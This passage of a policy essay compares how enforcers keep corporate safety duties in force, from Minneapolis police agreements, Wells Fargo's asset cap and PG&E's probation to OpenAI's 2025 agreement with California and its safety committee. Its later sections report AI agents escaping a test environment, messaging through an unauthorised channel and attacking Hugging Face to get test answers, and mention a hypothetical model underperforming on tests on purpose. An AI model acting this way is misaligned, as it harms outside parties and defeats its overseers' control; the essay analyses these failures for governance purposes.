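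No judge had approved the federal decree by May 2025, when the new administration asked to drop it. Judge Paul Magnuson agreed within a week and barred the department from filing the case again. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Federal judge signs off on Trump administration's move to dismiss MPD consent* (2025), Magnuson had "grave misgivings" about the decree. He wrote that it contained no data a court could use to evaluate progress, and that the $750,000 a year for a monitor would be better spent hiring police officers.

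The state agreement stayed in force. Only the court can end it, and only when the city and its police have reached "full, effective, and sustained compliance", according to the Minnesota Department of Human Rights' *Court Enforceable Agreement*. The outside evaluators were still publishing findings in January 2026. According to Kamani (2026), in *Minnesota Department of Human Rights vs. Minneapolis Police Department*, they praised the new policies and the training on the use of force, but found that the department wrote policies slowly and handled its backlog of misconduct cases unevenly, and that many officers had no time for extra training.

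This is fairly good evidence that a second enforcer can keep a duty in force when the first one leaves. But the mayor promised to carry out every reform in the 169-page federal decree without being ordered to, so the agreement may not be the only reason the duty lasted. The agreement also hasn't yet faced a state government that wanted to end it.

A second enforcer can also give the first one an excuse to leave. Magnuson called federal oversight "superfluous" partly because the state was already supervising the city, and Galeotti's memorandum treats another regulator's oversight as a reason not to appoint a monitor. An AI developer could similarly argue that California already supervises its safety framework, even though California's law requires no outside examiner and lets the company rewrite the framework.

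The Minneapolis agreements didn't match, either. According to the Minneapolis City Council's *Trump DOJ moves to end Minneapolis's federal consent decree*, city leaders said the federal decree covered reforms missing from the state agreement, and after the dismissal a council member set out to add its provisions to the state agreement. It would have been safer to put every duty in both agreements from the start and to state that neither enforcer's rights depend on what the other does.

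Sharing one monitor between two enforcers can reduce the extra cost and the risk of conflicting instructions, which are the usual objections to having two. The city had set aside up to $1.5 million a year for the state's evaluators, and a separate federal monitor would have raised the yearly bill by as much as half. The parties foresaw this, and the state court extended its deadlines so that one team could apply to monitor both agreements. That team would have interviewed each officer and read each policy once, then reported to both authorities.

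Authorities that share an examiner can still give conflicting instructions. For example, one might want an AI developer to test a model for another month before release, while another wants it released quickly because it fixes a security flaw in the current model. The agreements need a rule for resolving such conflicts, for instance that the stricter instruction applies unless a court decides otherwise. Without one, the company can follow whichever instruction it prefers.

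### What a court can add

If a court has to approve the end of an agreement, it is harder for an enforcer to release a company quietly. The agreement must state the court's role clearly. The long dispute over whether the FTC can change Meta's order without a judge is partly about a settlement that did not make this role clear.

A court can do less about an enforcer that has lost interest. Judges normally act on requests from the parties, so if the enforcer never reports a breach, the judge may never hear of it. Judges also differ. O'Connor wanted more accountability than the prosecutors did, while Magnuson worried that the city's politicians would blame the court for the police department's failures.

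A settlement with an AI company could give a second authority, or a named public-interest body, the right to ask the court to enforce it. In Boeing's case, the victims' families had the strongest reason to insist on reform, but they were not parties to the agreement. Companies will resist such a right because more people could sue them, and a poorly chosen body might sue over trivial lapses. The right could be limited to serious breaches, such as a release without any review.

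### Wells Fargo and a penalty that lasted until the work was done

Once a company has paid a fine, finishing its reforms sooner saves it money only by reducing the risk of another fine. A restriction that stays until the reforms are complete, by contrast, burdens the company for every month it delays.

Suppose a company can finish its reforms in three years, or in two if it spends an extra $300 million. After a one-off fine, it has little financial reason to spend the money. If a restriction costs it $50 million a month until the reforms are finished, finishing a year early saves $600 million, twice the extra spending.

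The best-known American example is the growth limit that the Federal Reserve, which supervises large banks, placed on Wells Fargo in February 2018. Employees had opened millions of accounts and credit cards without customers' permission. The bank could not grow beyond $1.95 trillion in assets, its size at the end of 2017, until it improved its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve (2018) also announced that the bank would replace four directors that year, and it made every current director sign the order.

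Tim Sloan, then chief executive, told analysts that the bank might satisfy the Fed by the end of September 2018. The bank later moved its estimate to early 2019, then to sometime after 2019, and then stopped giving one. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it (Federal Reserve, 2025).

The cap was expensive. While it was in force, other large American banks grew by 18.5 to 141.8 percent, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, but Wells Fargo barely grew. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* reports that its market value fell from nearly $300 billion at the end of 2017 to $157 billion five years later, while JPMorgan Chase's rose slightly. The scandal itself and some poor business decisions may also explain part of that fall.

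It also got senior management's attention. Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in 2019, said he spent more than half his time on the controls that regulators wanted. A typical fine would be unlikely to take up a chief executive's time for years.

It is harder to tell whether the cap made the bank behave better, because there was no similar bank without a cap to compare it with. Regulators fined Wells Fargo $250 million in September 2021 over continuing problems in its mortgage division, and it agreed to a $3.7 billion settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in December 2022. The bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, complained that new products and efforts to grow had delayed reforms, even with the cap in place. The cap was supposed to make the bank hurry, but it lasted seven years, although the repairs may have been much harder than Sloan thought.

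The Fed treated the details of its demands as confidential, so outsiders couldn't follow the bank's progress, and both the bank's critics and its defenders complained. A lobbying group for large banks wanted the Fed to either explain where Wells Fargo stood or remove the cap, and the Wharton professor David Zaring called the process "problematically untransparent". One practical advantage for the Fed was that keeping the cap in place used no federal resources, as Todd Phillips, a former lawyer at another bank regulator, pointed out. The cap would therefore have stayed in place even if the Fed had stopped paying attention, because the bank had to go to the Fed to have it lifted. A deferred prosecution agreement, by contrast, lapses unless prosecutors act.

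### PG&E's five years of probation

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, was closely supervised but faced no comparable restriction. After its conviction over a fatal gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, it began five years of federal probation in January 2017, under a monitor and an unusually persistent judge, William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022), Alsup wrote that the court had tried hard to rehabilitate the company and that he "must acknowledge failure".

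By Alsup's count, PG&E started at least 31 wildfires during its probation, which destroyed 23,956 structures and killed 113 people. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter for one of them. Alsup accepted that drought and a warming climate had made the fires worse, but he blamed PG&E for starting them. For decades it had neglected to clear dangerous trees from around its power lines, and nearly all the fires from its local distribution lines during probation involved such trees. He estimated that when the probation ended, PG&E was still at least seven years from catching up on this work.

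One safety measure from those years is especially relevant to an imposed review. After a series of fires in 2017, Alsup proposed requiring PG&E to switch off lines near dangerous trees before windstorms. The company objected strongly, arguing partly that customers depended on the power, and Alsup reluctantly settled for urging it to act. PG&E then adopted a shutoff programme on its own. In 2019, the programme's first year, there were severe windstorms but no fires from PG&E's distribution lines. Photographs taken afterwards showed hundreds of trees and branches lying on lines that had been switched off.

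Customers complained about the blackouts, and PG&E relaxed its criteria to keep more lines on. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. Alsup thought the relaxed criteria had put more lines at risk. One good year followed by a fire doesn't prove that the change caused the fire, but the sequence is familiar. The company had a safety measure that worked but annoyed customers, and it could weaken the measure without asking anyone because the measure was voluntary.

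A formal condition of probation would have been harder to weaken. Because PG&E had outsourced most of its inspection work to contractors, Alsup eventually required it to hire and train at least thirty inspectors of its own, and he regretted not requiring more.

PG&E's case suggests that a determined judge and a monitor are not enough if the company can wait until their oversight ends. The comparison with Wells Fargo is imperfect, though, because a bank can fix its controls by spending money and management time, while PG&E had a vast backlog of physical work and operated in forests that were getting drier. The court also couldn't easily have stopped PG&E from supplying electricity, and an authority can credibly threaten a severe restriction only if the public can bear the consequences.

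### A comparable restriction on an AI developer

The Wells Fargo cap let the bank keep serving existing customers but stopped it from growing. An equivalent for an AI developer might let it keep offering its current models but prevent it from releasing a more capable one until it had fixed its safety review. The authority could also limit how much computing power the company uses for training, or how many new customers it takes on.

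Each version has gaps. A ban on releases would still let the company use a stronger model internally, where some of the risks arise. A limit on computing power is relatively easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. A limit on customers wouldn't stop a single customer from misusing a model in a way that could cause a disaster. The restriction should fit what went wrong. A ban on new releases suits a company that released models before reviewers had finished, but not one whose staff ran dangerous models internally without checks.

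The incentive would be far stronger than the one created by the first fine available under the state AI laws, which is at most $1 million. If a new model would add $20 million a month to a developer's profits, a delay of a day and a half would cost the developer as much as the maximum fine.

The restriction's severity also makes it harder to use. Wells Fargo survived seven years without growing, but a leading AI developer that could not release a new model for seven years would probably no longer be one of the leaders. Even six months could do lasting damage. An authority would hesitate to impose such a ban, and the company's investors, employees and customers would press it not to. A milder restriction may therefore deter more, because the authority would be more willing to impose it.

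A restriction would also harm the public, because people and businesses would wait longer for better tools, including tools that improve security or medical research. Some customers would move to competitors, as happened when Wells Fargo's assets were capped. *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025) describes research which found that the bank lost 2.2 percent of aggregate bank deposits because of the cap, and that many of those deposits went to regional banks. If a developer's rivals have weaker reviews, a restriction could send users to riskier models for a while.

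The Fed reduced one such harm in April 2020 by loosening the cap so that Wells Fargo could lend more to small businesses under an emergency pandemic programme. According to Banking Exchange, the bank had initially limited its share of that lending to $10 billion, and received more than 170,000 expressions of interest in two days. An order restricting AI releases would need similar exceptions, at least for security fixes and for changes that make an existing model safer. It should also name who decides what qualifies, because otherwise the company could call almost any new model a safety improvement.

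### Three ways to end the duty

Agreements usually end on a fixed date, after a period of sustained compliance, or when the company has shown specified results. They can also combine these conditions, and the choice affects how the company behaves from the start.

| End condition | What favours it | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Everyone knows the cost in advance, and nobody can prolong the duty unfairly | The company can wait, and the duty ends even if the problem remains | PG&E's five-year probation |
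| Sustained compliance | One good inspection is not enough | The company may follow procedures that no longer reduce the risk | Minneapolis's agreement with the state |
| Demonstrated results | The company gains by solving the problem, and can choose how | Results may be hard to measure, and the enforcer may set a vague or moving target | The Wells Fargo order |

A fixed end date is attractive in criminal cases, where the government shouldn't be able to supervise a company forever. But the date doesn't depend on how much work the company has to do. Alsup could see that PG&E needed at least seven more years, and victims asked him to extend the probation, but the closest precedent seemed to limit it to five years. He invited prosecutors to request an extension, ABC10 reported, and when they declined, he let the probation expire.

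Less than a week after the probation ended, a California agency awarded PG&E a safety certificate. The company had met all the requirements in the relevant law, according to the University of San Diego's *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (2022). The agency and the judge were answering different questions. If the only condition for ending a duty is that the company has met formal requirements, the company could be released while the danger remains. Requiring a long period of compliance has the same weakness unless someone also checks that the procedures work.

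### Crediting results instead of promises

In *Follow-up Enforcement* (2021), Andrew Jennings makes the most developed argument for tying the end of a case to results. According to Jennings, authorities usually reduce a company's penalty when it signs a settlement, in return for reforms that they hope will prevent further offences. The company gets the reduction whether or not the reforms work. If it offends again, the authority can in principle withdraw the reduction, but that threat is weak because officials prefer new cases to old ones and may never detect the new offence. Revoking an agreement also requires internal approval and may lead to a legal fight. It tends to be all or nothing, and officials don't want to hurt employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong.

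The figures he cites support this. The advocacy group Public Citizen found 38 companies that had faced another criminal enforcement action after a deferred or non-prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice. Only seven suffered consequences for breaching the earlier agreement. In some of the other 31 cases, the new offence may have been unrelated or the earlier agreement may already have ended, so prosecutors did not necessarily ignore a clear breach in every one.

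Jennings would reverse the order. The authority and the company would first agree on objectives, the full penalty and the largest reduction the company could earn. Managers would decide how to meet the objectives. On an agreed later date, the authority would check for violations and reduce the penalty according to what it found.

For example, a company might face a penalty of $100 million with a possible reduction of $40 million. Under the usual approach, the company pays $60 million when it signs, and the authority has to fight for the rest if the reforms fail. Under Jennings's approach, the company owes the full $100 million until it earns a reduction. If it achieves half of what it promised, it pays $80 million.

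This also makes an inattentive enforcer less harmful. If officials forget the case, the company doesn't get its reduction, so it will remind them. The arrangement also leaves managers free to change a reform that isn't working, such as an outdated test.

The approach can still fail if the enforcer wants to be lenient, because they can declare almost any result good enough. Companies also have a reason to hide violations when their penalty depends on how many they have. Jennings therefore wants the enforcing authority to search for small violations that nobody would otherwise notice.

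In a related proposal, Haugh and Chen would measure how employees behave before a monitor starts work and again afterwards, and judge the monitor by the difference. Zimmer's case shows why a monitor's activity alone is a poor measure. A few years after an expensive monitorship for paying kickbacks to doctors, the company needed a second monitor for bribing foreign officials, and then a third when it violated the agreement that settled the bribery case.

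### Measuring results when disasters are rare

Crediting results is harder when the result is the absence of a catastrophe, as it is under the frontier AI laws.

A good review might leave a developer with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a bad one with a 2 percent chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would then be about 95 percent with the good review and 90 percent with the bad one. An enforcer would therefore learn almost nothing from five such years about which review the company has, even though the yearly risk is twice as high with the bad one.

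The enforcer has to measure something that happens more often than disasters. It could count releases made before the assessment was complete, problems reviewers raised that nobody answered, or safeguards the company promised but did not install. These resemble Jennings's small violations and come from the same weaknesses that could allow a disaster.

Even then, there may be few cases to check. If an examiner checks eight major releases and finds that the company reviewed all of them properly, the true failure rate could be as high as about 31 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 60 properly reviewed releases, the upper limit falls to about 5 percent. A developer may take many years to make 60 major releases, so the examiner would have to include smaller updates and decisions about internal use. The calculation also assumes that the cases checked are typical, but a company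 that knows which ones the examiner will pick can review those more carefully than the rest.

An agreement could define sustained compliance by a number of decisions as well as by years, because two years without a serious failure means little if the company released only one model in that time.

Counting small violations can also lead a company to neglect risks that aren't on the list, a danger that Shirley's findings raised. The enforcer should therefore be able to change the list, within limits that stop it from changing the requirements each time the company is close to meeting them. It should also publish the criteria, because secrecy makes it easy to suspect favouritism or unfair delay. Wells Fargo's investors, its critics and the public could not tell how close the bank was to meeting the Fed's demands.

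### Reducing supervision in stages

An agreement can end in stages. In Minneapolis the city could ask for an evaluation after four years to end the whole agreement, or to remove the parts it had completed, according to the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder (2023). Removing finished parts rewards early progress and lets the evaluators concentrate on what remains, but it works best for reforms that are hard to undo. If the city can complete a training requirement, get it removed and then cut the training budget, the progress may not last.

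The Fed released Wells Fargo in two stages. To have the cap lifted, the bank had to adopt and implement acceptable plans and complete an outside review of the improvements, according to the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent*. The rest of the order stayed in force. Wells Fargo had said in 2018 that a second outside review would then assess whether the improvements were effective and would last. The Fed ended the whole order in March 2026, nine months after lifting the cap (Federal Reserve, 2026).

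The arrangement let the Fed see how the new controls worked once the bank was free to grow. But the Fed gave up its most powerful restriction before the review of whether the improvements would last, and nine months was a short time to find out. When the Fed lifted the cap, Fed governor Michael Barr credited management leadership, board oversight and strict supervision, and said all three "will need to continue", according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). So Barr, at least, did not think the bank could keep up the improvement without supervision.

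For an AI developer, the examiner might start by checking every major release, then check a random sample, and later make a few unannounced inspections a year. If a sample turned up serious failures, the examiner would automatically return to the earlier level of checking. A restriction on releases could also ease in stages, with some customers getting limited access before a full launch.

Reducing supervision in steps is probably the most useful of the options for a designer who wants lasting effects. The record of corporate monitors suggests that good results under close supervision are weak evidence of what happens later. With a stepped reduction, the enforcer can watch for a relapse while it still has the power to respond. This requires keeping some staff on the case for years after the scandal, when officials would rather work on something new. The agreement can help by making the company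 pay for the later inspections and by keeping the restrictions in place if those inspections don't happen.

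## Giving reviewers the power to stop a release: the OpenAI agreement

OpenAI's safety reviewers can stop a release, a power that the FTC's 2020 order did not give Facebook's outside assessor. In October 2025, OpenAI promised two state attorneys general that its reviewers would keep this power. The promise is part of the most detailed agreement on safety review that any authority has made with a frontier AI developer. Less than nine months later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test.

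OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later built a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because state attorneys general supervise charities. After they intervened, OpenAI proposed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.

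The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on conditions, not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. California's conditions are in a 28-clause contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments.

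### What the agreement gives the reviewers

The reviewers are the members of the Safety and Security Committee, all part-time directors. Clause 9 keeps the committee under the Foundation's board, so the company's board can't abolish it. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". The Foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. The Attorney General receives a copy, but OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which actions need approval.

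Clause 11 lets the committee require OpenAI to reduce a risk, or even halt a release, when the model is below the risk level at which OpenAI's own rules would block it. Suppose tests put a new model just under the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability, but the reviewers suspect that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. The committee can block the release until it sees better tests, whereas a rule based only on the threshold would allow it.

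The committee's power to stop a release makes the agreement stronger than the state AI laws, which let a company weaken its own framework. OpenAI could also raise its thresholds, but the committee could still block a release. The Foundation must tell the Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority, although the clause sets no minimum notice period.

Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This protects a director who votes for an expensive delay from the complaint that it hurt shareholders. It is much less useful for catching a director who votes for a fast release to benefit shareholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely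 believe that a fast release does this by keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. The mission and the share price would then both be reasons to release, and nobody could show which one had decided the vote.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's (clause 10). The first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they are sent about safety. But the clause doesn't require managers to tell the chair about a problem they haven't told the directors about.

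Clause 18 also makes senior company staff available to the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. It doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, so unless they ask, state officials could attend every scheduled meeting without speaking to the people who review the models.

Clause 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to any of four things:

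- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that weakens the Foundation's special shares, which carry the right to appoint the company's directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

All four concern ownership, purpose or location. OpenAI doesn't have to notify the state under this clause when a test goes badly wrong, when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, or when the company and the committee disagree.

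### What the agreement leaves out

No outside examiner checks whether the committee's reviews work. Clause 20 lets the Attorney General hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require the 21 days' notice, such as a merger. The Attorney General cannot use it to hire experts to study how OpenAI tests its models.

The committee has no guaranteed staff of its own either. Clause 13 requires the company to supply the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The written terms are generous and better than the arrangement at NASA, where the programmes under review controlled the safety budget, but they depend on someone on the Foundation's board asking for the support.

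The agreement sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the state would have to prove the breach and persuade a judge to order a remedy. The Attorney General also reserved all rights and made the decision not to object conditional on OpenAI having supplied accurate information, so the state might be able to reopen the whole matter if OpenAI had misled it. But undoing the restructuring of a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026 would be too drastic a response to a late report or a skipped review.

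OpenAI also got what it wanted when it signed, the feature of ordinary settlements that Jennings criticised. The state would have kept more leverage if part of the restructuring had depended on a later check of how the committee was performing.

The agreement lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, so OpenAI can't wait for it to expire, as PG&E could with its probation. But unlike in Minneapolis, no judge has to approve ending it, so a future attorney general could release the company by written agreement. Delaware's separate statement provides some protection against that.

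CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics already considered the nonprofit's control nominal and saw many ways the for-profit company could end up making the decisions.

### The committee's first year

The best evidence that the committee affects decisions is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, quotes the testimony in a review of how OpenAI has kept its promises. Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He also said that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback.

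No such count is public for Meta's reviews. The OpenAI count comes from the committee's own chair, Kolter, but he gave a specific number while testifying in court. The fact that the committee has held up products is evidence that its review is more than a formality.

The number of delays is still hard to interpret. In the quoted testimony, Kolter doesn't say when the delays happened, how long they lasted, what caused them or how many models the committee reviewed. The committee was already working under a board resolution from September 2024, more than a year before the agreement, so one or both delays may have happened before the agreement. California and Delaware may have preserved a review that already worked rather than created one, which would still be an achievement.

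#### The second independent director

When OpenAI signed the agreement, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. Clause 14 required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one current Foundation director besides the committee's chair "serve only on the NFP [nonprofit] Board".

In July 2026 OpenAI added the same two directors to both boards. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

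Whether this appointment satisfies clause 14 depends on what "current" means. If it means someone who was a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. If it means anyone who is a director at the deadline, he qualifies. Delaware's version avoids the problem because it requires only that the Foundation have at least two directors, including the chair, who don't serve on the company's board. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics that grades the company on its promises, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, about six weeks before the deadline.

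The stricter reading would have reduced the overlap between the boards more. After Christiano's appointment, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still served on both boards. But Christiano may be a more demanding reviewer than any of the directors who could have switched. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

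#### The missing mission report

Clause 17 requires the company to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. OpenAI had published none when Not For Private Gain checked in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether it has published one since.

The clause doesn't require the report to cover the committee's work, so a report on research breakthroughs and charitable grants would satisfy it. The coalition asked OpenAI to report when the committee had delayed or halted releases, what staff and funding it had, and how it learned of safety incidents. With several consecutive years of this information, an outsider could begin to see whether the review was losing its effect.

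### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) got out of a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models and were taking a test of hacking ability. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get answers to the test. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

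The attack followed two months of warning signs. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's later disclosures, as Not For Private Gain compiled them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents working on separate tasks start exchanging messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. A team notices in May but does not understand the significance. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the hacking test but advise that stopping it "was not required". |
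| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after a repair. |
| Between 7 and 16 July | About 700 agents take part in an attack on Hugging Face lasting roughly two and a half days. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose models were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the models were its own. |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had done this. It had tools for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests, as it acknowledged in its account of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

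In similar accidents, models from Anthropic and Meta also entered other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious, partly because so many agents coordinated and partly because OpenAI continued after noticing early signs.

#### What the committee knew

Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by 10 September, and OpenAI had not answered questions about Kolter's position, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (CNMO科技, 2026).

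The most important dates in the table are 27 June, when someone at OpenAI decided to let a test continue despite suspicious activity, and 7 July, when someone decided to restart testing after the agents had crashed a server. Both look like safety and security decisions, and clause 8 allows the company's directors to consider only the mission when they make such decisions. But engineers and security staff probably made these two, in which case the decisions never came to the directors for a vote.

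OpenAI may have kept its promise about information even if the committee didn't know about the problem. Clause 10 entitles the chair to what the company's directors receive. Staff who thought a test didn't need to stop had little reason to brief the directors about it, so the chair could have attended every board meeting and read every board paper without learning of the problem. Similarly, the emails of worried NASA engineers never reached the managers of Columbia's flight.

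If the committee heard about the crashed server and accepted the restart, that would be a worse sign for the agreement than if it heard nothing, because it would have had the information it needed to use its authority and failed to act. Minutes of the committee's meetings between May and July would probably show whether it knew and whether it asked the company to stop. The state could seek them in court.

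### California's lawsuit

The state had been under pressure to act before the attack. In May 2026 a coalition had asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit the agreement and evaluate whether the Foundation's governance provided independent oversight, according to an Economic Security Project press release. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the incident (the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

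On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

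The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the state, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint's introduction doesn't specify how serious most of the incidents were, and they could range from a minor breach of instructions to another attack.

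OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI points to its technical report, a separate independent report it commissioned, stronger safeguards and a new process for disclosing such behaviour. On the day of the suit, it announced that outside assessors would begin working inside the company. It says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to.

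The complaint, by contrast, accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

#### A suit that doesn't rest on the agreement

The complaint's first page lists two legal grounds, unfair competition and public nuisance, but not breach of the 2025 agreement. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention the agreement, and neither does Xinhua's coverage or Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). The agreement could still matter later in the case, for example as evidence of what OpenAI had told the state about its oversight.

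California had good reasons to use other laws instead of the agreement. To win under the agreement, it would have to prove that OpenAI broke a particular clause. Most of the clauses cover board membership and approval powers, and none requires OpenAI to contain its experiments. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and public nuisance law lets a court order the company to end the danger.

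The penalties may still be small. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who read one. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

The agreement also seems to have been a poor source of information. Under clause 18, OpenAI must give the Attorney General's office "timely information about its operations" before regular meetings. Nothing about those meetings is public, and they may have been useful on other subjects. But by September the state needed subpoenas to learn about the incidents, and in November it was still complaining that it didn't have the full list. If the agreement had required OpenAI to report every loss of control within a few days, the state would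 have had a specific promise to enforce.

Because the committee belongs to the Foundation, its records may become evidence in a lawsuit against the Foundation. Those records might reveal what the committee's members knew, but the risk of disclosure also gives the Foundation's lawyers a reason to advise them to write less down. Meta raised the same problem about its assessor's reports.

Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December there were no reports of a ruling or a further filing.

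### Why the power to stop a release did not stop the tests

The committee has delayed models, but OpenAI's tests still caused serious harm. One explanation is that the committee focuses on releases, while the attack came from unreleased models.

Legal power only partly explains this. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, and its approval right extends to company actions relating to safety, so it could probably have ordered OpenAI to suspend a test. But a release comes to the committee for a final review and waits until the reviewers are satisfied, so even a request for more data delays it. A test apparently goes ahead unless somebody objects, even if the committee doesn't know about it.

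A designer could change that default for a short list of events. For example, if a model reaches a system it was not supposed to access, the company would have to suspend the test, tell the committee within a day, and get written approval before restarting. Under this rule, the restart on 7 July would have needed the committee's approval. The list has to be short because a large developer runs many tests, and a committee that had to approve all of them would soon do so without reviewing them.

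More power over tests would not help much if the committee had no staff to follow them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the company, although it has hired people to give away money. Lack of money can't be the reason, since the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a more likely reason at the *Musk v. Altman* trial when he described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

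The committee may get help from company staff under the agreement on resources, which is also secret. Their help is valuable because they understand the models, but they work for the organisation under review and may hesitate to tell the committee that their own managers were wrong. When OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, they addressed their open letter to the committee, among others. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, explained that they did so because the committee was responsible for overseeing safety. So at least some staff thought they could take a complaint to the committee. With a small staff of its own, the committee would have people to investigate such complaints.

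The committee's independence is harder to judge than its staffing. Apart from Kolter and Christiano, every possible member is also a director of the company the committee reviews. By the coalition's count, six of the ten directors in place before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, some as heads of companies that are OpenAI customers. Such directors know the business well and aren't necessarily lenient, but they have to be willing to delay a product while also answering for the company's growth.

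*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that all three companies ultimately resolve tensions between mission and money in favour of money. Kolter's two delays are only weak evidence against that while nobody knows how much they hurt OpenAI's business. If the committee held back a major model for two months while a rival released its own, Lévesque's claim would be hard to maintain for OpenAI, but a three-day delay would prove very little.

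The evidence is consistent with a committee that handles the decisions it sees reasonably well but has too little reach and too few people to cover the rest. It doesn't show that the committee is a formality, or that a better-staffed one would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's security team saw the warning signs and misjudged them, and the committee's staff might have done the same.

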